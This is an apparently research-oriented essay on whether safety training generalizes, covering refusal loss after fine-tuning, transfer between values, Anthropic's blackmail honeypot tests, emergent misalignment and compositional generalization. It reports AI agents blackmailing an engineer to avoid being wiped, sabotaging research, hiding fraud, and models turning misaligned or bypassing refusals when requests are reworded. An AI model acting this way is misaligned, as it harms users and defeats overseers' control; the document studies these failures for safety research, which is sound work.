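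| Safety training beforehand | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 6.2 → 75.4 | 7.3 → 63.6 |
| Developer's own and 256 refusals | 0 → 85.7 | 0 → 72.4 |
| Developer's own and about 10,000 refusals | 0 → 59.6 | 0 → 67.5 |

The researchers also picked the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training, judging by their gradients. After training on these, the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests, so a few examples that conflict strongly with safety training don't explain the loss of safety.

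The size of the loss depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. The method in the table changes every weight, and it also lowered the Llama versions' scores on a test of general knowledge by 13 to 16 points. The released Llama model answered 6.2% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. With LoRA, a common method that restricts each layer's update to a few components, it answered 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

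Ten safety examples reversed the damage from fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, bringing the rate back to 0%, and 50 did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. The researchers conclude that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to detect harm largely intact but disrupts the step that turns detection into refusal.

Part of their evidence is that starting answers with an apology such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version trained on 256 refusals, without changing its weights. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because a fixed apology would also start the answer to a harmless question. The result shows that the model can finish a refusal that has been started for it, but not that it can tell when to refuse.

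In another experiment, copying the original model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal. This was nearly inevitable, because the model computes its next token directly from those activations. The better evidence is that the signal for refusal still grew through the fine-tuned model's middle and late layers, while the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher.

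If a few bits of information are enough to make a model refuse rather than comply, a few bits may be enough to make it comply again. In ordinary instruction data, the assistant nearly always does what the user asks, so a hundred such examples may favor complying in every case. A model may therefore easily lose a behavior it learned from a few examples. But adding more examples gave only limited protection. As the table shows, about 40 times as many extra refusals lowered the final rate by 26 points in Llama and by 5 in Qwen, and both models remained unsafe. Examples that all teach the same response may strengthen it without making it last.

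### Triggering a response and learning its boundary

The studies of restoration show that a developer can trigger refusal with few examples in a model that has already learned to refuse, but not how many examples the model needed to learn when to refuse. In the one-example study, the model learned this from pretraining on a vast amount of text and from the developers' own safety training, which the count of one example leaves out.

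There are also signs that these models' boundary is not the intended one. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles while keeping their intent. A small Qwen 2.5 model complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style. The second figure overstates how often users would get harmful answers, because it is for the style that worked best. They also switched the reasoning mode of Qwen 3 models on and off without changing the weights. The model with 1.7 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 31.7% of harmful requests with the mode off and 40.8% with it on. For the model with 8 billion weights, the difference was only 1.7 points and could have been due to chance. Neither the style of a request nor the reasoning mode should affect whether a model refuses.

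A better test of uptake would use a distinction the model could not have learned already, such as the hospital's rule about wards. Researchers could train a model on a known number of examples from both sides of the rule, then test it on pairs of requests that differ only in the feature that matters. Repeating the test after unrelated fine-tuning would show whether the model still follows the rule. None of these studies did this.

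The closest result is from the harm detectors described earlier, which missed many unsafe messages in unfamiliar categories until researchers added examples of each, as few as 50 in one case. But those detectors used the model's activations, which already partly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The activations may not contain similar distinctions for a company's private policy, or for the consequences of a tool that didn't exist when the model was trained.

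## Whether training on one kind of situation carries over to others

A developer can find out how a model groups situations by training it in some of them and measuring what changes in the rest. Researchers call this change "transfer." Suppose a company trains an AI purchasing agent to turn down gifts from one supplier. Afterwards it turns down gifts from every supplier, but it still hides late deliveries from its manager. For this training, gifts from different suppliers are one kind of situation and late deliveries are another, even if the trainers considered both a matter of honesty.

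Measuring transfer tests whether a model has learned the trainers' kinds more directly than examining its activations does. A shared internal direction shows that the model represents two requests alike, but training on one may still leave the response to the other unchanged. If training transfers too little, the model's kinds are narrower than the trainers' kinds, and the training has gaps that the trainers don't know about. If it transfers too much, each example also teaches things that nobody intended.

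Transfer between situations varies in degree, and training on situation A may change an AI's behavior in situation B more than training on B changes its behavior in A. Transfer therefore can't sort situations into exact classes as an equivalence relation does, but it can show which situations a developer may safely leave out of training.

### From chat to tools

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI agents from several developers faced invented ethical dilemmas. In one, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behavior from its Claude models.

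Researchers considered three explanations for misconduct by the Claude 4 models: safety training had accidentally rewarded it, it had spread from training in other skills, or safety training had left a gap. They settled on the third. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for earlier models that people mainly talked to, but it didn't carry over to models that took actions.

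The researchers suspect that a model falls back on its pretraining where safety training leaves a gap. They suspect it then treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in such a story would. To support this, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still did so fairly often under its own name.

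*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that we should expect such failures. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. A test question might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to infer the replacement from an email about an upgrade, surrounded by lunch plans and a fire safety policy. The agent also has many more possible actions, gets feedback after each one, and may have a memory and instructions to plan ahead. Ordinary safety training is closer to the test question than to the agent's work.

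Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests as agents. In another experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a misaligned model on human ratings in the standard way, and it then behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks with tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that this evidence is preliminary. They add that other companies put models into scaffolds that the developer never sees, so training in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

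Anthropic tried a simple way to narrow the gap. It added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (instructions given before the conversation) to chats in which a user makes a harmful request. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for them. Mixing these altered chats into reinforcement learning made the model improve faster on the agent tests. The post's introduction calls the effect substantial, but its results section says "small but significant". The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

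Who proposes the harm may matter more than whether the model has tools. In the chats, a user proposes it and the model has to refuse, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model has to reject a plan of its own. If so, chat examples could carry over to agents as long as they taught the right thing, and Anthropic's most successful examples were chats.

### Ten thousand refused temptations

Anthropic first tried to reduce misconduct by training on situations like the test. The test was a set of honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In these, it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't misbehave. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average misconduct rate from 22% to only 15%.

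They then generated new answers with a system prompt telling the model to think carefully about ethics, openness and human authority, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant again declined every time, but now it usually explained why.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant declines | about 30 million | 15% |
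| Similar scenarios, assistant declines and gives reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios of the same sort, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows cover the same sort of situation and show the same action, but they differ in how much the answers reveal about the rule behind it. In one transcript without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a rival system before a comparison of the two. It discusses its goals at length and then rejects sabotage in a sentence. That answer fits a general rule against sabotage, but it also fits a narrow rule about boats. Fewer rules fit the answer in a transcript with the extra instructions, where an AI in charge of security plans to object through the proper channels and explains that changing its performance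 data would falsify records.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence of transfer. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, the person in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses act on more of the network without human approval, after an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to say how much, asks what went wrong that time, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Nothing in this resembles an AI blackmailing someone to save itself, yet 3 million tokens of such advice did as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test.

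This result also depended on the answers. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no added data. Covering a kind of situation therefore did little until the answers were good enough, which could be easy to miss when planning training as a list of situations to cover.

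Training close to the test also failed to improve conduct elsewhere. In Anthropic's automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehavior, the models trained on scenarios like the test didn't improve, while the model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behavior. A commenter on Herd's post cited Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a trial of much the same idea as Herd's. It is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods, so its test score was no longer a guide to its general conduct.

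The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both lowered one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These are a company's results on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and the main test has only three scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that a rate of 0% on it doesn't rule out harmful conduct in situations they haven't tried. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations by testing models from several developers, including Anthropic. They found agents that secretly altered code, helped to hide fraud, mislabeled data and coached people to leak confidential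 information. They adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so their results don't measure how common these failures are. The results do show that fixing the known kinds of misconduct had not prevented all the others.

### Same examples, different lessons

If reasons influence what a model learns from an example, a developer might teach the reasons first. A team in the Anthropic Fellows Program, led by Chloe Li, tested this with a method called Model Spec Midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written description of how a model should behave. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model is trained on invented memos, blog posts and research reports that discuss and explain the spec.

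The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment on two identical models. One read documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux, to pro-American values. The other read documents that attributed the same preferences to affordability. Both models then received the same fine-tuning on those preferences. Afterward, the first model took pro-American positions on policy, and the second came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion.

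The models were fine-tuned on the same examples, so those examples alone can't have determined what the models would do outside the subject of cheese. This is a practical version of Goodman's "grue" puzzle. The examples fit both rules, and the text each model had trained on earlier determined which rule it applied to new cases. Counting the examples, or the situations they cover, therefore leaves out part of what determines transfer.

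The team also tested scenarios in which an agent learns that it will soon be shut down. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two of Alibaba's open models misbehaved. Deliberative alignment, the method used for comparison, trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers.

| Model | Before | Deliberative alignment | Model Spec Midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
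| Qwen3 32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |

According to The Decoder, the method also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples for comparable results. Specs that explained the values behind their rules worked better than bare lists of rules. Models given only rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible act that a rule forbade. The team tested only this one form of misconduct and did not check whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that its own documents kept their effect through reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but it used a different method and different models.

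### Insecure code and bad advice

Transfer can also spread unwanted behavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also told users that AIs should enslave humans, suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and invited a bored user to try the expired medicine in the cabinet. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning.

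Three comparisons help to show what the model had generalized from:

- Secure code, with otherwise similar training, didn't produce the effect.
- The same insecure code didn't produce it when the user asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class about security.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests didn't produce it either. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually went on refusing such requests.

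The second comparison rules out the code itself as the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intention the answers imply, and that an assistant who slips flaws into a stranger's program seems malicious. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action. The third comparison shows that harmful behavior isn't a single kind for these models, since training affects unprompted harm to users and compliance with harmful requests separately.

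*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict that models trained to do harm in one subject would also do harm in others. Soligo and colleagues found that learning to do harm in general was a more stable and more efficient solution than learning to do it only in the training subject. An earlier summary of the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they obtained the narrow solution. They trained on bad medical advice while penalizing any change in the model's behavior on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. A developer can therefore confine what a model learns to a chosen subject, but only by also training on examples from outside it.

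The transfer is also uneven and partly follows superficial features. Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code models gave more bad answers when a question asked for a reply formatted like code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varied from question to question, and that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could predict how well it behaved on that question afterwards. So transfer depends partly on how the model already grouped the questions.

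*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for more caution. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed at first to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Anyone measuring how few examples reverse a behavior should check for such accidental differences, because a model may be responding to the length of the answers rather than their content.

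A behavior may even carry over through features that people can't see. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. No list of subjects or values would group these number sequences with malicious advice.

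### Sixty-six values and what they carry with them

Each of these experiments tests whether one narrow kind of training carries over to a few other situations. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured transfer systematically in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). They started with an existing list of 211 behaviors in Anthropic's constitution, removed those that were vague, hard to test or near-duplicates, and kept 66, which they call values. Examples are giving honest feedback on creative work, answering legal questions substantively, and treating instructions inside a user's document as information rather than commands.

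The researchers trained models on one value at a time. The first method used 4,000 pairs of answers per value and trained the model to be more likely to give the answer that better expressed the value. Existing collections had enough pairs for only 49 of the 66 values. The second method trained the model on 5,000 generated conversations that demonstrated the value. The researchers applied both methods to four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights and compared the same 49 trained values in each of the eight set-ups.

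To measure the results, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be the average score, from 0 to 1, for how far a model acts on some value w before training, and a′ its score after training on another value v. The transfer from v to w is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a)/a if it fell.

A score that rises from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so the transfer is 0.25. If the score instead falls to 0.45, it loses a quarter of its value, so the transfer is −0.25. A transfer of −1 means the model no longer ever acts on w. With 49 trained values and 66 tested ones, each set-up gives 3,234 transfers.

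Training on a value raised that value by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, depending on the set-up, and also changed other values. In the set-up for which Liu and colleagues give both figures, the trained value rose by an average of 0.33, and other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. The largest fall was 0.79. Some of the falls are built into the test, because each scenario forces a choice between two values, so a gain for one is a loss for the other. Still, a developer who trained one value would change many others about half as strongly.

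The researchers then tested whether they could predict these side effects in advance. They turned each value into a list of numbers in several ways and checked whether transfer was higher between similar values. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. A text model's similarity scores for the values' written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05 with transfer. The best methods used the model's own activations, for example by applying the difference-in-means method to answers that support a value and answers that oppose it, and reached a correlation of 0.45.

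The activations predict side effects, but only weakly. The correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank. A method based on similarity could reach at most about 0.89, because transfer differs slightly by direction and similarity doesn't.

The 0.05 figure may make written descriptions look worse than they are. Each description was a single phrase, and a general-purpose text model, not a person, rated their similarity. The researchers had also removed near-duplicates, the pairs for which similar wording would most probably have meant similar behavior. When they gave the same text model examples of answers instead of descriptions, its predictions improved considerably.

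The models produced similar maps of how alike the 66 values are, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the eight set-ups. This gives some support to Wentworth's idea that different minds arrive at the same concepts, although the models were probably trained on much of the same text.

The transfers themselves had an average correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.94 between two models trained by the same method, even when they came from different developers, but only 0.58 to 0.69 between the two methods, even for the same model. The kinds of situation found by measuring transfer therefore depend on the training method and the data as well as the model, so a developer who maps them under one method can't rely on the map after switching to the other.

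Liu and colleagues also grouped a separate list of 266 values, which an earlier study had drawn from people's conversations with Claude. Using activations, they sorted them into four clusters:

- attunement, such as supporting users' relationships and emotional growth
- rigor, meaning careful reasoning and good work
- stewardship, or concern for society and for people outside the conversation
- integrity, which covers honesty and professional norms

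They then checked whether this grouping put together values that had transferred in similar ways in the main experiment. It scored 2.61 standard deviations above random groupings, while two existing lists of categories scored 0.95 and 1.62. This isn't evidence that there are exactly four kinds of value, because the clustering method returns as many clusters as the researchers ask for, and a score above chance doesn't mean that the clusters are cleanly separated.

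### Few kinds, but not the listed ones

When training on one kind of situation changes a model's behavior in very different ones, that is evidence that the situations reduce to a few kinds. Training on six thousand programming examples changed what a model told people about their marriages, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail. These results would be surprising if a model had a separate disposition for every sort of situation, but they make sense if its conduct depends on a few underlying traits, perhaps including something like good faith toward the people affected. A developer who shaped those traits would improve conduct in situations that nobody had listed, as Anthropic's advice data seems to have done.

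A trait such as good faith doesn't supply the right response. A well-meaning assistant can still tell a man that his nitroglycerin and sildenafil are both safe if it doesn't know they interact. It can help a son move his mother's money because it has lost track of whether his authority is still valid. The evidence of broad transfer is about whether a model tries to behave well, and most of it comes from tests of flagrant misconduct such as blackmail. A model could still need to make a very large number of distinctions to succeed when it tries.

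Because descriptions only weakly predict transfer, they may also be a poor guide to which values to train on. Suppose a company can train directly on only ten of the 66 values and hopes the effects will carry over to the rest. If it chooses ten whose descriptions seem to span the list, the figure of 0.05 suggests that it would do little better than choosing at random. The failed survey of experts also suggests this. If situations do fall into a few kinds for a model, those kinds aren't the ones people write down, and a developer who checks training against a written list can't tell which situations the training has affected.

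Developers can at least measure transfer, and because results agreed across models, a company might test a training method's side effects on a small model before using it on a large one. These tests wouldn't yet cover the most dangerous cases. Liu and colleagues left out values concerning extreme risks, such as not threatening humanity's survival, because models refused to write the bad examples that the method requires. Their table therefore doesn't show whether training in ordinary honesty and care carries over to those cases.

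## New combinations of familiar elements

The fourth premise, combination, is that a model can respond properly to new mixtures of features that appeared separately in training. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization and have studied it mostly in small networks on artificial tasks, where they can control exactly which combinations appear in the data.

### What makes a combination new

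Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether image-recognition models can recognize new combinations of familiar elements. Their lay summary gives the example of someone who has seen only green squares and blue triangles but easily recognizes a green triangle.

Interpolation is easier than combining familiar elements in new ways. The four-tined fork in Herd's example lies between three-tined and five-tined forks on a single scale, so a response that suits both neighbors will probably suit it too. Learning a new element is harder, because nobody can work out what a triangle looks like by recombining squares and colors. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) counts a test as compositional only if every component in it also occurred somewhere in training, a condition called compositional support. This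 condition is necessary but not sufficient for a model to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, a model fitted its training images almost perfectly but failed on new images made up entirely of figures that had appeared in training.

Whether a situation is a new combination also depends on how we divide it into elements. A question about taking nitroglycerin with sildenafil combines two familiar drugs, but the danger comes from their interaction, so a learner could just as well treat the pair as a new element.

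### Learning to jump

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "walk left" becomes a left turn and a step. They trained recurrent networks, then the leading type for translation, on some of the commands and tested them on others.

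| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Longer commands containing "turn left", which training showed only alone | 90.3% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Longer commands containing "jump", which training showed only alone | 1.2% |

In the last test, the network's training had included "walk", "run" and "look" in every sort of command, including "walk twice". A person who had learned all that and the meaning of "jump" would immediately understand "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier for the network because its training had included the action of turning left in other commands, such as "walk left".

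The first row shows that a random test can be misleading. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right, because nearly every test command resembled several in the training set.

Lake and Baroni accepted that a network trained on "jump" only by itself may have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. The network then gradually learned to combine "jump" with other words. It got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right after training with 8 of these longer commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization.

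In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used an ordinary transformer, the design behind today's language models, but changed how it was trained. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each task had its own invented words and rules, a few worked examples, and new instructions that recombined the words. Since the meanings changed from task to task, the network couldn't succeed by memorizing them.

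In Lake and Baroni's tests with a made-up language, 25 people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and a network trained by meta-learning did so 82.4% of the time. On SCAN's "jump" test, meta-learning cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the error rate was 100% on SCAN's longer sequences and on new sentence structures in a second benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles ones the network has practiced, but doesn't extend to kinds of recombination it hasn't practiced. A network that handles one way of combining familiar elements can therefore still fail at another.

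### Twenty modules, three at a time

The SCAN networks were small. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) asked whether ordinary networks learn to combine elements if they are large enough and see enough different tasks.

The setup has M modules, which are the elements. A fixed rule turns each selection of up to K modules into a task. If the modules are objects, for example, the rule could draw the selected objects as a scene. With 20 modules and exactly 3 in each task, there are (20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140 possible selections. With 40 modules there are 9,880. For a fixed K, the number grows roughly in proportion to Mᴷ.

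This count ignores order. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) defines tests in which modules act one after another, so order matters, and a module can repeat. Twenty modules then make 20³ = 8,000 sequences of three. This is closer to an AI agent's situation, because deleting a file and then backing up the folder has a different result from backing up the folder first.

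A network could memorize each of the 1,140 tasks separately, but its size would then have to grow with the number of tasks. It could instead represent the 20 modules and the rule that combines them. Redhardt and colleagues proved that an ordinary network can do this for a broad class of tasks in which each module is a grid of numbers. The rule multiplies each selected grid by a strength and adds the results, and the sum serves as the weights of a small network that computes the answer. To approximate every such task to a given accuracy, a network needs at most a fixed number of neurons plus an amount proportional to the number of modules. Going from 20 modules to 40 multiplies the number of tasks by almost nine but at most doubles this bound on neurons.

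The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Redhardt and colleagues therefore trained networks on some tasks and tested them on the rest. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With 16 modules, 3 of them used in each task, R² on unseen tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00. Results were similar whether the network received a list of the modules, a description in words or a few examples of the task.

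Results improved as the number of distinct training tasks grew, and the number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Results also improved with network size, which is more surprising, because a larger network has more room to memorize. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that networks tend toward simple solutions, and that representing the modules is simpler than memorizing the tasks. They say it is an open question which conditions guarantee that training finds the general solution.

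The theory assumes part of what the combination premise claims. It defines a family of tasks so that the length of the shortest program that combines the modules grows slower than exponentially with K. This excludes families in which every combination has its own arbitrary result, such as one where a coin toss decides the right response to each mixture of features. The result therefore shows that networks can learn to combine elements when a fairly short rule governs the combinations, but it can't show that right conduct follows such a rule.

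### Modules that never meet

Redhardt and colleagues found that networks generalized only if the training tasks sufficiently covered the space of possible tasks. Sufficient coverage does not require training on most of the combinations.

Every module must occur in at least one training task. If one of the 20 never does, the network can't learn it and will generally fail on the 171 tasks that include it.

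The modules must also be connected through the tasks in which they appear. *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with six modules used two at a time. If training includes only the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6, every module has appeared, but a learner that fits the training data perfectly will still fail on the pair 1–6. If training also includes the pair 3–4, the learner can handle every combination.

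The learner fails because it sees only what mixtures of modules do, never a module by itself. It has to choose an internal arrangement for each module, and modules that occur together must have matching arrangements for their sums to come out right. Modules 1, 2 and 3 will match one another, and so will 4, 5 and 6. But nothing in training makes the first group match the second, just as two workshops can each number their parts consistently but use different numbers. Adding the pair 3–4 to training makes the two groups match. Redhardt and colleagues extended the point to any learner. Without a connection between the groups, several different sets of modules would produce the same training data, so no learner could tell from the data which set was right.

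Schug and colleagues proved that the number of training tasks needed to generalize to every combination of modules grows only in proportion to the number of modules. With 20 modules in groups of three, seven groups are enough to include every module, but they leave the modules in six unconnected sets. Connecting them all takes ten groups, because the first supplies three modules and each later one must share a module with an earlier group, so it adds at most two. By the theorem, four tasks for each of the ten groups, with the modules at different strengths in each task, would be enough to generalize to all 1,140 possible groups. That is 40 tasks in all.

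That figure is a best case, because the theorem assumes unlimited examples of each task and a learner with the same modular design as the process that generates the tasks. It also assumes the learner has no spare capacity, since a learner with extra modules could use a separate one for each training task and miss the shared structure. Redhardt's ordinary networks did better as they grew, so spare capacity seems less of a problem for them, but nobody has proved that 40 tasks would be enough for them.

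Finally, each module must appear often enough in training. In experiments with 16 modules, networks still generalized well when a few modules were much more common than the others. They did noticeably worse when a few were much rarer, probably because a network can memorize the few tasks that contain a rare module.

Anthropic's safety training had a similar gap, since it rarely combined harmful requests with tools. But adding tools to the chats helped only a little, so this gap was probably not the main problem.

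### Rules that adding can't reach

A network trained on connected mixtures that include every element may still respond wrongly to a new mixture if the right response isn't a sum of effects it has learned. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) proved an exact limit of this sort for kernel models, which represent each input in a fixed way and learn only how to weigh the parts of that representation. Under some conditions, such as when a neural network is very wide, a kernel model approximates well how the network learns.

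They consider descriptions in which two inputs are more alike the more features they share. A kernel model of this kind can learn any training data. On a new input, however, its answer is always a sum of contributions, one for each feature and one for each group of features that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. With two features, the answer for a pair seen in training is

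f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂,

where f₁ and f₂ are the contributions of the separate features and f₁₂ is that of the pair. For an unseen pair there is no f₁₂, so the answer is f₁ + f₂.

Suppose a model has two tasks. The first is to say how many milligrams of paracetamol someone has taken. Its features are whether they took a painkiller containing 500 mg and whether they took a cold remedy containing 300 mg. The second is to decide whether to translate a document, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its features are whether the document is in French instead of English and whether the reader reads French instead of English. The reader needs a translation when exactly one of these is true, a rule known as exclusive-or.

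| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | In training | Paracetamol, right answer | Paracetamol, sum | Translate, right answer | Translate, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 500 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 300 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 800 | 800 | 0 | 2 |

In both tasks, the model learns the three training rows perfectly by giving each feature its own contribution. In the last row, adding these contributions gives the right amount of paracetamol in one task, but in the other it leads the model to recommend translating a French document for a French reader, with twice the usual confidence.

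A model could get that last row right by accident if it stored the three training answers as facts about those particular pairs and gave the separate features no weight, because the sum for a new pair would then be 0. But it would also wrongly predict that someone who took both medicines had taken no paracetamol.

The accident is impossible when training omits more pairs. Suppose training includes documents and readers in Swahili and in Khmer, but none of the four ways of pairing these two languages. The sums for the two matching pairs (Swahili with Swahili, Khmer with Khmer) have the same total as the sums for the two mismatched pairs, because both totals contain the same four contributions. So no set of contributions can put both matching pairs below a cutoff and both mismatched pairs above it.

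This limit is less severe when only small groups of features interact. If training includes nitroglycerin together with sildenafil, the model can apply what it learned about that pair to patients whose other features differ. But it can't work out the contribution of a pair it has never seen. A model that has other ways to learn could also avoid the limit. A language model that already tracks whether two languages match can solve the translation task using the contribution of that one feature, just as a model that already tracks authority needs few examples about the mother's bank account.

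Kernel models can get new combinations wrong even when the right answer is the sum of the parts. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, a model has to add two numbers between −4 and 4 but trains only on pairs that contain a zero. It learns these perfectly but gives only two-thirds of the right total for other pairs, so 4 + 4 comes out as about 5.3. Part of what it learned about each training pair was specific to that pair and doesn't carry over to new ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this memorization leak. By their formula, the model would give eight-ninths of the right total if its training data combined four of the values, instead of one, with all the others.

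The second problem is shortcut bias. In another task, one feature determined which of two others mattered. In the hardest version, that feature alone could predict two-thirds of the training answers. Image networks trained on this version relied on this shortcut and did worse than chance on the combinations left out of training.

The theory described these deeper networks fairly well. Sums of contributions predicted most of their answers, and the totals shrank as the formula implies. But Lippl and Stachenfeld do not bound how far a deep network can depart from the theory. They did not test large language models, and they say other learning mechanisms could overcome the limits.

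### More mixtures or more examples

Uselis and colleagues measured how many combinations of features an image model must see in training to recognize those features in new combinations. They arranged two features in a grid with, for example, a row for each color and a column for each shape. They trained a network on images from some cells, then tested whether it could name both features in images from the others.

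When each feature had three values and networks trained on two combinations per value, they were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy on the others fell by 27% to 95%. Quadrupling the number of images from the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy on unseen ones still fell by 60% to 80%. Training on more combinations did help. Networks that saw fewer than a tenth of them did no better than chance on the rest. Those that saw between a quarter and three-quarters got 60% to 80% right, and those that saw more than three-quarters got over 90% right on most of the datasets.

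If a developer had to train on three-quarters of all combinations, relying on a network to combine familiar elements would save very little training. But Uselis and colleagues also proved that two combinations per value are enough when the network represents each combination as a sum, so that its activations for a green triangle are a "green" part plus a "triangle" part. With ten colors and ten shapes, that means training on 20 combinations instead of more than 75. However, networks trained from scratch developed such representations only after seeing a large share of the combinations.

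A pretrained model might already have them. The researchers tested several, including CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINO, which learned from images alone. These models did better than networks trained from scratch and got some features right more than 90% of the time, but none was reliable on every feature. CLIP was best at color, and the second version of DINO was best at shape. The test favored the models because it used only two labeled features at a time. The networks trained from scratch had a further advantage, since the researchers picked the best version by its score on the test set.

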